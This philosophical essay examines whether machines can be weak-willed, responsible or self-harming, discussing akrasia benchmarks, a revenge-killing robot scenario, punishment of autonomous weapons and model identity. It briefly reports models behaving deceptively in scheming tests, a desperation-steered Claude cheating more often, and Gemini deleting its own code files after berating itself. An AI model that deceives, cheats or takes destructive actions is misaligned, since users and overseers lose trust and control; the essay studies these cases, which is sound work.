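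Philosophers dispute the second half of this asymmetry. In Frankfurt's story, Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems blameworthy if what he did was wrong. Fischer and Ravizza therefore think that praise and blame require the same kind of control. But they agree with Wolf that someone can deserve praise without having been able to do otherwise, so a responsible agent need not be capable of failing. The swimmer who could not have left the child to drown still deserves praise, unlike an infant, who is exempt from both praise and blame.

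Someone who does wrong was clearly able to fail, so on Wolf's view the question about Dan is whether he could have put the phone away because of what the message would do to Ines. That question brings back Watson's difficulty. An agent that always acted on its judgment would avoid the difficulty, but it could still do terrible things if its judgment was bad. Wolf would then ask whether it had been able to judge better, as she asked about JoJo.

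## Weakness of will in machines

A program that always does what it calculates to be best cannot be weak-willed. But a program can contain conflicting instructions, and a trained network can work out the right answer and then do something else. Whether this counts as weakness of will depends on whether the machine still judges another act to be better while it acts, as Dan did when he sent his message, and on whether it could have held back.

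### A robot that takes revenge

In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (2014), Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues worry about a military robot that kills prisoners in revenge even though it knows it ought not to. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents an eight-condition definition of weakness of will for such a robot. The table gives the conditions in words and in a simplified version of the original symbols. In the symbols, o is the obligatory act, f is the forbidden act, and t is the time of f. B, D, K and I mean that the robot believes, desires, knows and intends something, respectively, and O(o) means that it ought to do o. Γ stands for the other information about the robot, and ⊢ means that one statement follows from others.

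| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot believes that it ought to do o | B(now, O(o)) |
| 2 | It desires to do f | D(now, f) |
| 3 | Doing f rules out doing o | f → ¬o |
| 4 | It knows this | K(now, f → ¬o) |
| 5 | When it acts, its desire overrides its belief | I(t, f) and not I(t, o) |
| 6 | It does f | happens(f, t) |
| 7 | It does f because of the desire | Γ with D(f) ⊢ happens(f, t), but Γ without D(f) does not |
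| 8 | It later believes that it should have done o | B(later, O(o)) |

The definition treats a robot as a fixed base, like an operating system, to which engineers add modules. The robot is akratic if all eight statements follow from the base and modules together, so the weakness can arise without anyone deliberately building it in. In the example, a small humanoid robot called Robert starts out in rescue work with a self-defense module. Enemy robots called sparkbots have knocked it over and damaged it, and it now desires to destroy any sparkbot it can. Its handlers later add a module for guarding prisoners, which they believe they have shown to be safe. Robert then captures a sparkbot under orders to hold it unharmed. It proves to itself that it ought not to destroy the sparkbot, and then destroys it. In a second version, ethical reasoning built into the operating system restrains the desire.

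The definition comes close to describing Dan, but it has some problems. As worded, the fifth condition requires the desire to override the belief at the moment of acting. The formal version requires only that the robot intends f and does not intend o, and it places the belief at "now", which can be earlier than the action. A robot that changed its mind just before acting, as Socrates thought people do, could therefore pass the formal test. The eighth condition, which Bringsjord and Giancola label "regret", seems too strict, because someone who gives in and then persuades himself that he was right has still been weak. The definition also doesn't require that the robot could have resisted. In the example, Robert's desire for revenge can range from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible), and at 5 Robert would be acting under compulsion.

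*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, by Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, treats self-consciousness and self-control as conditions of free choice. In their simulation, a virus takes over a robot whenever it intends to help an injured comrade, and makes it attack him instead. A robot that can't monitor its own actions carries out the attack, and its rules for inferring intentions then force it to conclude that it meant both to help and to harm. A robot that can monitor and control its actions foils the hijacking. The hijacked robot acts against its judgment, but it isn't weak-willed, because the attack comes from the virus and not from anything the robot wants.

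Bringsjord and colleagues nevertheless deny that Robert could truly suffer from weakness of will. They think only persons can, because a person must have phenomenal consciousness and a robot can't have it. A robot can have only an "intellectual" version, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Pollock. They see the difference in the fifth condition. One state overrides another mechanically in a robot, whereas a person who gives in usually feels a surge of raw emotion, which they despair of capturing in logic.

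But Austin took his second helping of dessert calmly, and he was still weak-willed. Bringsjord and colleagues could reply that Austin was at least conscious, but strong-willed people are conscious too. Consciousness would matter more if really wanting revenge required feeling something. Robert would then have no desire to give in to, and the objection would apply to everything Robert is supposed to want, whether or not it gave in.

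### Habit against planning

Robert's desire for revenge is part of the story its designers wrote for it. A doctoral dissertation by Julia Haas (2014) looks for the causes of such conflicts in the human brain. She argues that people act against their better judgment when several decision systems interact badly. Neuroscientists commonly distinguish three such systems. One produces inborn responses, such as flinching from pain. Another stores habits, which reflect how well an act has turned out before. A third plans by working out what an act would lead to now. Each system in effect assigns a value to the available acts, and these values can conflict.

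Computer scientists build habit and planning into programs that learn from reward, so a machine could have the same conflict. A common rule for updating a habit is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose that the restaurant's chat system has often posted corrections in the group chat, where the cooks respond quickly, and that its habitual value for posting has reached 10. The owner then decides that corrections should be private and sets a penalty of −10 for each public one. With α at 0.1, one penalty hardly changes the habit:

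10 + 0.1 × (−10 − 10) = 8

The planning part takes the new rule into account immediately and assigns a value of −10 to posting and 5 to sending a private message. The habitual value of a private message is 0 because the system has never sent one. These numbers are invented. Suppose the system adds the planning and habitual values, giving the planning value a weight that depends on how much time the system has.

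| | Post in the group chat | Send privately |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening (planning has half the weight) | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 8 = −1 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 |
| Busy evening (planning has a fifth of the weight) | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 8 = 4.4 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 |

The system sends the message privately on a quiet evening but posts it on a busy one, even though its planning still ranks posting far below sending it privately. It would take four penalties in all to stop the system from posting on busy evenings.

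Socrates could say that this system does exactly what it judges best, because the combined total is its judgment. This objection has some merit, since the program has several numbers and none is labelled "judgment". We would have better reason to call the planned value its judgment if the system also used that value elsewhere, for instance to answer when someone asked what it ought to do, or to criticise its own behaviour afterwards. Dan uses his judgment in these ways. A small learning program doesn't use its planned value like this, but a larger one might.

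Many conflicts with habit are not akratic either. A man who sets out for a friend's house on Saturday but drives to his office has made a slip, because for the moment he wasn't thinking about where he ought to go. The chat system is different, since its planned value is active when it acts but has too little weight. It is less clear whether the system could have held back. By Smith's standard it has the capacity to, because it holds back on quiet evenings. But Dan can notice that he is losing his temper and make himself slow down, whereas the system's weights depend only on the clock. A learner that gave planning more weight when the stakes were high would have something closer to self-control, and its failures to do so would look more like weakness.

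### Giving in to a leading question

Researchers can't directly observe a language model's planned and habitual values, so they compare what the model says with what it does. Cosmos Institute's *The Last Temptation of Claude* gives three conditions for acting against oneself: the agent must have a standard, be aware of falling short of it at the time or soon afterwards, and struggle. The third condition is doubtful, since Austin gave in to temptation calmly, but the other two are a fair test of the evidence.

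*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) introduces an Akrasia Benchmark of 132 questions on established facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. A model answers each question in four forms. The baseline is the plain question, for instance what the capital of France is. The second form rewords it, the third repeats it after about 250 tokens of filler text, and the fourth adds a temptation, which may be a claim that many people give another answer, a multiple-choice question with a decoy, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts an akratic slip whenever a model answers the baseline correctly but another form incorrectly. The table shows how often models kept to their correct baseline answers. The ranges cover four ways of selecting words from a model's predictions.

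| Model | Reworded | After filler | Under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

Temptation reduced every model's consistency more than rewording or distraction did. Larger models resisted social pressure better but did slightly worse with the leading questions. Yang admits that the method is coarse and the questions too easy. The models in the table are also small, and developers have since released far stronger ones.

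A more basic difficulty is that a slip, as Yang defines it, need not involve any conflict. Someone who switches her answer from "Paris" to "London" after hearing everyone else say "London" may have changed her mind, or she may suspect a trick and start guessing. She comes close to weakness of will only if she still believes it is Paris and says "London" to fit in. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it records only the two answers, not what the model believed when it gave the second.

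Yang also asked 11 models whether, all things considered, scheming is the best course of action. All of them said no, although some had behaved deceptively in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Yang takes this as a strong sign of akrasia. The results are better evidence that models don't always apply the principles they state. If Dan had told a friend on Sunday that nobody should humiliate their staff, that alone wouldn't make him weak-willed on Monday, because he might not think of it then, or might decide that Ines was an exception. He was weak-willed because he kept writing while thinking he ought to stop.

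### Reasoning correctly and acting greedily

An experiment that Schmied and colleagues report in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) comes closer, because the model reasons and acts in a single response. The researchers used tasks like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A player has to balance playing a machine that has paid well against trying others that might pay better. One standard rule gives each machine a score:

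score = average payout + √(2 × ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of plays so far and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after ten plays, machine A has paid 0.6 on average over eight plays, B has paid 0.5 over two, and nobody has tried C. A scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and B scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02. C's score is unlimited, because dividing by a number of plays close to zero gives an enormous bonus. The rule therefore says to play C. A greedy choice, as the researchers define it, is the best-scoring machine among those already tried, which here is B.

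When Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B work through such a rule and then choose, 87% of its written reasoning was correct. Yet in 58% of the cases where the reasoning was correct, the model chose greedily. They call this a gap between knowing and doing. They narrowed it in a smaller version of the model by rewarding reasoning that led to good results. The smaller model then explored more and was less likely to repeat the action it had seen most often, though some of this tendency remained.

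Here the correct reasoning is still in the model's context when it chooses, so the model hasn't just answered two separate questions differently. It also has something like a temptation, since its training seems to have given it a tendency to repeat what it has already done. But it is unclear whether the reasoning amounts to a judgment. A student might fill in every line of a formula correctly and then circle the wrong answer because he doesn't see what the formula is for. Aristotle compared akratic people to beginners, so he might still have accepted the model as akratic. But his akratic person also gives in to appetite or temper, and the model needs neither to copy a number wrongly.

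### The gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure what a model believes and values without relying only on what it says. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a nine-by-nine text maze in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 steps, the model saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the model's location and whether it had the key from its internal activity. They estimated what it valued by finding the values that best explained its choices.

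They could then calculate how much value each move lost, judged by the model's own beliefs. Suppose that a model is 80% confident that it is in one square and 20% confident that it is in another. In the first square, going up is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and in the second the values are reversed. If the model goes right, its expected value is 0.2, when going up would have given it 0.8. The difference of 0.6 is the belief-action gap. If the model were certain of its square, it could always get 1, so uncertainty accounts for the remaining loss of 0.2. Only the belief-action gap resembles weakness of will, because the other 0.2 is lost through ignorance.

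When the researchers made the model choose at once, the average gap was 0.467. After the model had reasoned, the gap fell to 0.268. Reasoning therefore brought its actions more into line with its estimated beliefs, even though the classifiers' estimates of location became less precise. However, on the states held back for testing, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in estimating what the model values. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

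In three cases the researchers describe, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported that the wall was there. The researchers obtained these reports by questioning the model separately about the same position, so it may not have been using that knowledge when it moved, even though its behavior resembles that of a person who knowingly makes a mistake.

The study also tracked the model's preference as it reasoned, by stopping it at many points and forcing a choice. The preferred direction typically settled about halfway through. When the text also announced a choice, the preference nearly always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. By the last point tested, the forced choice always matched the move the model then made. Dan, by contrast, still opposed sending the message when he sent it. But a settled preference doesn't rule out weakness of will, because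 people can prefer what they judge to be worse. The written reasoning also affected the model's preference. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text.

The steering experiments on Claude are also ambiguous. Adding desperation made the model cheat more often, and desperation is a plausible temptation, but the model could have either given in against its judgment or changed its judgment. To tell these apart, researchers would have to show that the model's original judgment stayed in place and still affected its behavior, while something else decided its action.

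### Keeping a conclusion one rejects

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, proposes a test of this kind for belief. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its present evidence doesn't justify that belief. A model that outputs "this program is unsafe" and then "my analysis doesn't support that conclusion" may only have responded to two different prompts. The conclusion would count as a belief only if it guided the agent's further reasoning and actions, and the criticism would count as a judgment only if it affected how the agent reports its conclusion and whether it asks for a check. Agolli suggests changing the grounds for the conclusion and the grounds for the criticism separately. If each change affects only the one whose grounds were changed, the agent probably has two attitudes rather than one that it expresses inconsistently.

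Agolli also argues that such an agent may do well to keep the conclusion it criticises. Suppose an AI agent reasons correctly that hackers could exploit a piece of software. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns the agent, without pointing to any mistake, that investigations like this one are usually faulty. The agent accepts the warning and so judges its conclusion unjustified, but still believes it. A natural remedy would be a veto that requires the agent to drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

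Agolli tests the veto on a thousand imagined cases in which an agent has received such a warning. The warning is right in 900 of them, where the agent's reasoning was unsound, and wrong in the other 100. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. So far, always giving in to warnings is clearly better, since it scores 0 while ignoring them all scores 100 − 900 = −800.

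Now suppose the agent has an internal signal, perhaps a kind of confidence, which is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. When the agent assesses its own conclusions, it can't use this signal. Instead, it approves a conclusion only when a separate check of the reasoning is favourable.

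| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The agent is akratic in the 101 cases in the second row. The veto would make it drop all 101 conclusions, 57 sound and 44 unsound, and its score would fall from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the thousand cases overall, but it does badly where the veto applies because those are exactly the cases in which it conflicts with the better-informed signal.

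The self-assessment is still useful. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, gaining a point for each sound report and losing one for each unsound report, and can give up 0.2 points to have a conclusion checked first. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and withholding the unsound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The 39 approved conclusions are so reliable that checking them would lose more points than it saved. The agent therefore does best by keeping the disputed conclusions and using its doubts to decide what to check.

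Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works this way. Some research suggests that models' internal activity contains information about their mistakes that is missing from their self-reports. In a study by Orgad and colleagues, a classifier reading one model's internal activity scored 0.85 at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors, while asking the model scored 0.74, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the study concerns whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound, and it doesn't show that a model uses such information to resist a warning while its self-assessment can't use it. A conflict can also arise because the agent's reasoning is faulty and its self-assessment is right. For example, an agent might insist that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, when numbers in that ledger often repeat. In that case,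 the agent ought to give in. The conflict alone isn't enough to tell which case it is.

Agolli's argument resembles Arpaly's defence of Emily, who might be right to leave her chemistry program against her own judgment. But Agolli's argument is about belief, whereas weakness of will is about action. Agolli accepts that a self-assessment may deserve more authority over risky actions than over beliefs, so an agent might keep a conclusion but delay acting on it. A chat system that kept believing Ines had been careless, despite its doubts, might be reasoning well, but it would not follow that it should post a message it judged to be wrong.

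### Agents made of parts

In Agolli's example, one process keeps conclusions and another assesses them, so one might ask whether the akratic agent is really two agents that disagree. The same question arises for companies. Kenneth Silver argues in *Corporate Weakness of Will* that anyone who thinks a company can be responsible in its own right should accept that it can also be weak-willed. Weakness requires an agent to form judgments and act on intentions, and defenders of corporate responsibility already think companies do both. For example, a company might conclude after a careful review that it must repair a dangerous product, then keep selling it because each manager has a sales target to meet.

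In *Akrasia, Collective and Individual* (2003), Philip Pettit showed how this could happen even if every member is consistent. His point applies to machines too. Suppose the restaurant's chat system consists of three language models that vote, and it has a rule against posting anything private unless the person concerned has agreed. The models assess the message about Ines.

| | Is it private? | Has Ines agreed? | Post it? |
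|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Yes | No | No |
| Second model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third model | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Each model applies the rule correctly to what it believes. But a majority believes the message is private, and a majority believes Ines hasn't agreed. Together these beliefs imply that the system shouldn't post the message, yet a different majority votes to post it. If the system records the conclusion that follows from the first two columns but acts on the third, it acts against its own judgment even though none of its models does. Yang similarly suggests that small lapses in single models could add up to instability in groups of models, but leaves this for future work.

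This looks more like weakness of will than a single answer to a leading question does, because the system's judgment is on record while it acts. But Dan's desire to hurt Ines overcame his judgment, whereas nothing tempted the system as a whole. Its conflict came from the way it counted votes. Silver's company is a better example, since it has an interest in continuing to sell. In either case, there is weakness of will only if the whole is an agent with judgments of its own. Otherwise, one part has overruled another, and the person who designed the voting procedure should explain why.

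### Whether the judgment is the machine's own

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection to capacities that engineers put into a robot applies to Robert too. The engineers supplied both the belief that it ought to spare its prisoner and the system that produced its desire for revenge. When Robert acts on the desire, it hasn't betrayed its own values, because it never had any, only two incompatible sets of instructions from its makers.

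People don't choose their first values either. Dan's parents taught him to keep secrets, and his temper may owe a lot to his genes and the kitchens where he trained. If values had to be freely chosen to count as one's own, nobody's would, because a person needs some values in order to choose others. The fact that someone intended a machine to have certain values doesn't by itself make them any less its own, since parents often intend their children to be honest.

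Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that upbringing and manipulation work differently. In Mele's example of the twins, a manipulator replaces one twin's values by bypassing her ability to judge them. A good upbringing develops that ability, so that a child can later ask whether her parents were right. This difference is real, but it applies less well to machines, because a newly built machine, unlike the manipulated twin, has no values of its own for its engineers to override.

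Another of Mele's cases is closer to that of a language model. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he imagines a goddess who creates a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will perform a particular act thirty years later. He develops normally and deliberates as well as anyone. Some people conclude that he isn't responsible for the act, because the goddess planned it. Others reply that he differs from an ordinary person only in that somebody foresaw the result, since ordinary people's characters also have causes they didn't choose. The developers of a language model choose its training material and rewards, but they have much less foresight than the goddess and are often surprised by what the model does.

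What happens after training may matter more. As Dan grew up, he could reconsider what his parents had taught him, and they gradually lost the power to change it. A developer can retrain a model whenever its values are inconvenient, and the model usually has no say. A machine that could examine the values it started with, and keep or revise them for its own reasons, would have about as good a claim to them as Dan has to his. Without that ability, a machine that acts against its "better judgment" is more like an employee who breaks a rule he has never thought about than like Dan using his phone against his own better judgment.

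## Self-harm, and whether a machine has a self to harm

Dan hurt Ines by sending the message, and later that night he deliberately hurt himself by cancelling his job interview. People can be responsible for what they do without harming themselves. But an agent that can harm itself has something to lose, and some philosophers think blame and punishment make sense only for agents with something to lose.

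### Kinds of self-harm

People damage themselves for different reasons. Someone who drives home exhausted is imprudent. She accepts a risk to herself for the sake of something else, but would rather avoid the harm. A man who quarrels with every employer who treats him well is self-destructive, though he may not see the pattern until a friend points it out. In self-punishment, the person intends the harm. Dan cancels the interview because he thinks he deserves to lose the job. He is acting on his judgment, though it is a poor one, so he isn't being weak-willed.

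Clinicians use "self-harm" more narrowly, for deliberately injuring one's own body. People usually do this in response to distress. Many are trying to cope with feelings they find unbearable, and some also say they are punishing themselves. They need help rather than blame, because severe distress can weaken a person's control over what she does. She has also usually wronged nobody else, so there is little to resent. But it would be a mistake to adopt Strawson's objective attitude and see her only as a problem to manage. A friend can take her reasons seriously without blaming her.

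### Guilt and self-punishment

In the 1990s, reviewers of the research on guilt still found little evidence that guilty people want to suffer. In 2009, Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg reported evidence from two experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt*. In one, participants imagined that they had failed an exam, and guilt made them more willing to deny themselves a pleasure. In the other, participants came to believe that their lack of effort had cost a partner money, and they later fined themselves. People punished themselves in these ways when they had no way to make up for the harm. The researchers called this the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in Harry Potter who punishes himself for disobeying his master.

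Dan fits this pattern. He cancels the interview at night, when he can do nothing for Ines, and apologises instead once he can speak to her.

Brock Bastian and colleagues (2011) asked whether pain relieves guilt. Some participants wrote about a time they had rejected someone, and others about an ordinary interaction. According to Discover, the first group endured a painful but harmless laboratory test for longer. Afterwards, they reported less than half as much guilt as people who took a painless version.

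Remembering a rejection can make people sad or ashamed as well as guilty, so these results don't show that guilt in particular was responsible. Yoel Inbar and colleagues (2013) compared guilt with sadness. Their participants recalled something that made them feel guilty, sad or neither, went through one round of unpleasant stimulation, and could then change its strength for the remaining five rounds. GoodTherapy's *Guilt May Fuel the Impulse to Injure Oneself* reports that only the guilty participants increased it. Their guilt had also lessened by the end, but guilt may fade by itself, so Bastian's comparison is better evidence of relief.

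The experiments don't support GoodTherapy's conclusion that guilt motivates people to injure themselves, because the participants faced brief discomfort that researchers chose and supervised. That is very different from what someone in severe distress does alone. Any relief the participants felt also did nothing for the people they had wronged. Larger replications would make even the experiments' narrower finding more convincing.

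Nelissen suggests that self-punishment may relieve guilt because it shows the victim remorse when there is no less painful way to do so. This would explain why people punish themselves less when they can make amends. But Ines never hears about the interview, so Dan's self-punishment can't show her his remorse. Perhaps people usually punish themselves where others can see it, and do so out of habit even when nobody is watching.

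### Wanting what is bad

Dan's behaviour raises a puzzle about desire, because many philosophers have held that people want things only because they see some good in them. This view is known as the guise of the good. Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of it in *Intention* (1957). She argued that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say what is desirable about having one, we don't understand him. Even Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good, could say that he values his freedom from God.

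Michael Stocker attacked this view in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He describes a politician who in his youth cared about suffering people all over the world and worked to help them. The politician still knows how much good he could do, but he no longer wants to do it. Depressed people can also see as clearly as ever what would be good without feeling drawn to it. If people can see a good and not want it, they might also want something without seeing any good in it. Stocker thinks that a furious or despairing person may want to harm someone else or herself, and that the harm itself attracts her.

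Dan isn't a clear example, because he thinks losing the job would be just and so sees some good in it, even though it would be bad for him. A mother who gives up her career to look after a sick child also accepts something worse for herself. Such cases refute the claim that people always want what is best for themselves, but they don't refute the guise of the good.

Stocker needs someone who is attracted by the badness itself. Suppose a woman whose marriage has ended tears up the only photographs of her childhood. She treasures them, doesn't think she deserves to lose them, and expects no relief. A defender of the guise of the good could reply that she must want to express her grief, or to feel in control of something. This may be true of her, but if the defender would find a hidden good in every case, the theory no longer rules much out. David Velleman has objected that a Satan who pursues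 evil only because he finds something good in it is too well-meaning to be Satan. Stocker's description of despair seems closer to what people report, and it would mean that someone can harm herself intentionally without thinking the harm justified in any way.

### Duties to oneself

On Kant's view, Dan may be doing wrong. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that people have duties to themselves, including to develop their talents and not to damage their bodies or grovel before others, because they must treat humanity, in themselves as well as in others, as an end. Dan's thought that he deserves nothing better than his present job comes close to what Kant calls servility, which is behaving as if one were worth less than other people.

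Kant saw a difficulty with duties to oneself. A lender can forgive a debt, so if Dan owes something to himself, it seems he could forgive it whenever he liked, and then it wouldn't bind him. Kant answered by distinguishing Dan as a creature with inclinations from Dan as a free and rational being. The rational being imposes the duty, and the creature with inclinations has no power to cancel it. Another answer is that people can't waive every duty that protects them. Many people think, for example, that nobody can validly agree to become a slave. But this may show only that there is a duty to respect persons in general, rather than one that Dan owes to himself.

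Even if Dan is wronging himself, it is unclear who could blame him for it. Ines might urge him to go to the interview, but it would be strange for her to resent him on his own behalf. On Kant's view he should presumably feel guilty, but telling him so wouldn't help, because he is already punishing himself out of guilt. It would be worse to say this to someone who injures herself in distress. A kinder way to apply Kant's principle is to say that Dan matters as much as Ines does, so he has the same reason not to humiliate himself as he had not to humiliate her.

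### Having something to lose

Cancelling the interview punished Dan only because he wanted the job. The same is true of punishment by other people, and this suggests an argument for a condition on responsibility:

1. To hold an agent accountable is to be ready to sanction it.
2. A sanction has to leave the agent worse off.
3. Only an agent with something to lose can end up worse off.
4. So only an agent with something to lose can be accountable.

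Sacrifice also seems to require an agent with something to lose. Dan's apology in front of the other cooks means more to Ines because he gives up some pride to make it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a demanding version of the argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who is responsible for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and the aircraft has since learned from its own experience. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose its target. If the aircraft were only unpredictable, like a shell that might land in the wrong place, the officer would be responsible for firing it. But Sparrow thinks that the more an aircraft really chooses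 its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. On Sparrow's view, holding it responsible means treating it as a fit object of blame and therefore of punishment, and nothing counts as punishment unless its target suffers. People could dock the machine's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine it suffering as a result. A victim's grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that it had suffered only in a loose sense, from friction in its gears or from being unable to log on and play chess. Its suffering would have to matter so much that people would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition. He adds that sending a machine that did to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose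 of building it.

For example, after the restaurant's chat system posted the message about Ines, the owner could switch it off for a month, but the people who would mind are the cooks who rely on it.

The weakest step is the one from responsibility to punishment. A dying woman who makes a terrible mistake while using violence to defend other people could deserve blame even if she dies before anyone can hold her to account. Sparrow could reply that she is at least the kind of being that can suffer, but his own comparison with child soldiers is harder for him to answer. Children can suffer, but he thinks they are not fit for punishment because they can't fully understand the morality of what they do or connect it with the penalty. So the capacity to suffer isn't enough to make someone fit for punishment, and a machine that understood these things would have something the children lack, even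 if it felt nothing.

An ideal Stoic is another awkward case for the argument about sanctions. He thinks only his own virtue really matters, so a fine or a prison sentence would not trouble him, yet Ines could still blame him if he betrayed her secret. But he does care a great deal about how he acts. This suggests a weaker condition, that a responsible agent must care about something, so that other people's demands can matter to it. Suffering is one way things matter to people, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only way.

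### Punishing robots that cannot suffer

Some of Sparrow's critics accept that a robot may never suffer but argue that people could still punish it, or at least get what they want from punishment.

Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that any robot good enough to work among people will have to respond to criticism, because it will make mistakes that no fixed rules anticipate. It will need an internal state that represents what it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that leads it to revise how it judges similar actions. Such a robot could deserve blame within its own field of work, since blame is partly a way of telling someone that they did wrong so that they will acknowledge it. Cogley concedes that treatment that doesn't harm the robot may not strictly be punishment, so he uses "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot, such as disabling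 it in a way that expresses condemnation.

Cogley then asks why people insist on harm. If they punish to deter, teach, restore trust or express condemnation, he thinks punishment* can do the same. If they enjoy hurting wrongdoers, he thinks they should give up that desire rather than require robots to satisfy it. But this leaves out people who take no pleasure in wrongdoers' suffering and still think they deserve it. Cogley also admits that engineers could build a robot that corrected itself as soon as someone told it it had done wrong. Disabling that robot would teach it nothing more, so the punishment* would mainly benefit onlookers.

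Zając's reply in *Punishing Robots* starts from four functions of punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and retraining it rehabilitates it. Zając argues that the prospect of failing at its goal can deter even a machine that feels nothing, including fear. Suppose a robot's goal is for a human reviewer to declare its mission a success. Its orders are to clear a house of armed fighters, and if it kills any unarmed person, there is a 90% chance that the mission will count as a failure. Even if killing an unarmed person guaranteed that the robot could clear the house, its chance of success would be only 10%, so it would spare the person unless it estimated that doing so would leave it with less than a 10% chance.

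Another of Zając's examples shows a problem with this. A robot is allowed to kill at most three unarmed people in a house with four rooms, with three such people in each. If it clears three rooms without killing anyone, it has no reason to be careful in the last one and could throw in grenades. Zając takes this to show that people should supervise the robot and be able to change its orders. The example also shows how an allowance differs from a moral demand. The limit leaves the robot free to kill three people, whereas someone who understood why the deaths mattered would try to avoid every one.

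Only retribution is left, and Zając thinks it matters far less than sparing soldiers' lives. Governments already give up retribution for other goals, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity after the Second World War. Zając's argument is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that nobody should use such weapons. But it gives no reason to think the robot is responsible, since a fence can also prevent harm without being responsible for anything.

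### Weights, running copies and characters

If a responsible agent must have something at stake, it matters what a language model could lose, which depends on what the model is. "Gemini" can refer to a file of numbers, a single conversation, or a character with a recognisable manner that appears in millions of conversations.

The numbers, which engineers call weights, are the most durable of these. In ordinary use, nothing a model writes changes them. An agent with access to the right computers could delete a copy of its weights, but as long as other copies existed, the model would be as capable as before. Corrupting every copy would damage something, but it isn't obvious that the agent should care about the weights themselves, any more than Dan should care about his brain apart from what it lets him do and feel.

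A running copy, meaning the weights at work on one particular text, is easier to end because it stops when the conversation does. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that the network keeps no record of earlier exchanges. A copy seems to remember them only because a program feeds it the earlier text, and shortening or rewriting that text changes what it "remembers". Repeating the same request can also produce a different answer, and one network can run many agents at once. Perrier and Bennett conclude that it is hard to say where one agent ends and another begins, or whether the same agent has come back. If each copy were a self, an enormous number of selves would end every day, and a copy that stopped one sentence early would lose very little.

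A language model's character lasts longer than a conversation, has something like a reputation, and can insult itself. But Hamlet insults himself too, and no one is worse off for it. Unlike Hamlet, the model's character can send messages and delete files. Those acts can harm other people, but this doesn't show that they can harm the character.

In Dan, these things depend on one another, so an injury to his body hurts him now and may change who he becomes. In a language model they are separate, and damage to one may leave the others untouched. Developers could tie them together more closely. Perrier and Bennett note that companies have no bodies either, and keep their identity through stable institutions such as the law. A developer could likewise give an agent a permanent memory that only it could edit, a budget that could run out, and a record of its promises. Such an agent would at least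 have something to damage. Zare's three requirements for a character (stakes, a past that still affects the agent, and a lasting sense of itself) are a reasonable starting point for deciding whether the damage would matter to it.

### Gemini's self-abuse

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots in which the model appeared to berate itself after failing at a task, usually a programming one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports to between June and early August. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) reports that in one June case, Gemini called itself a fool that nobody could trust any more, then deleted the code files it had made.

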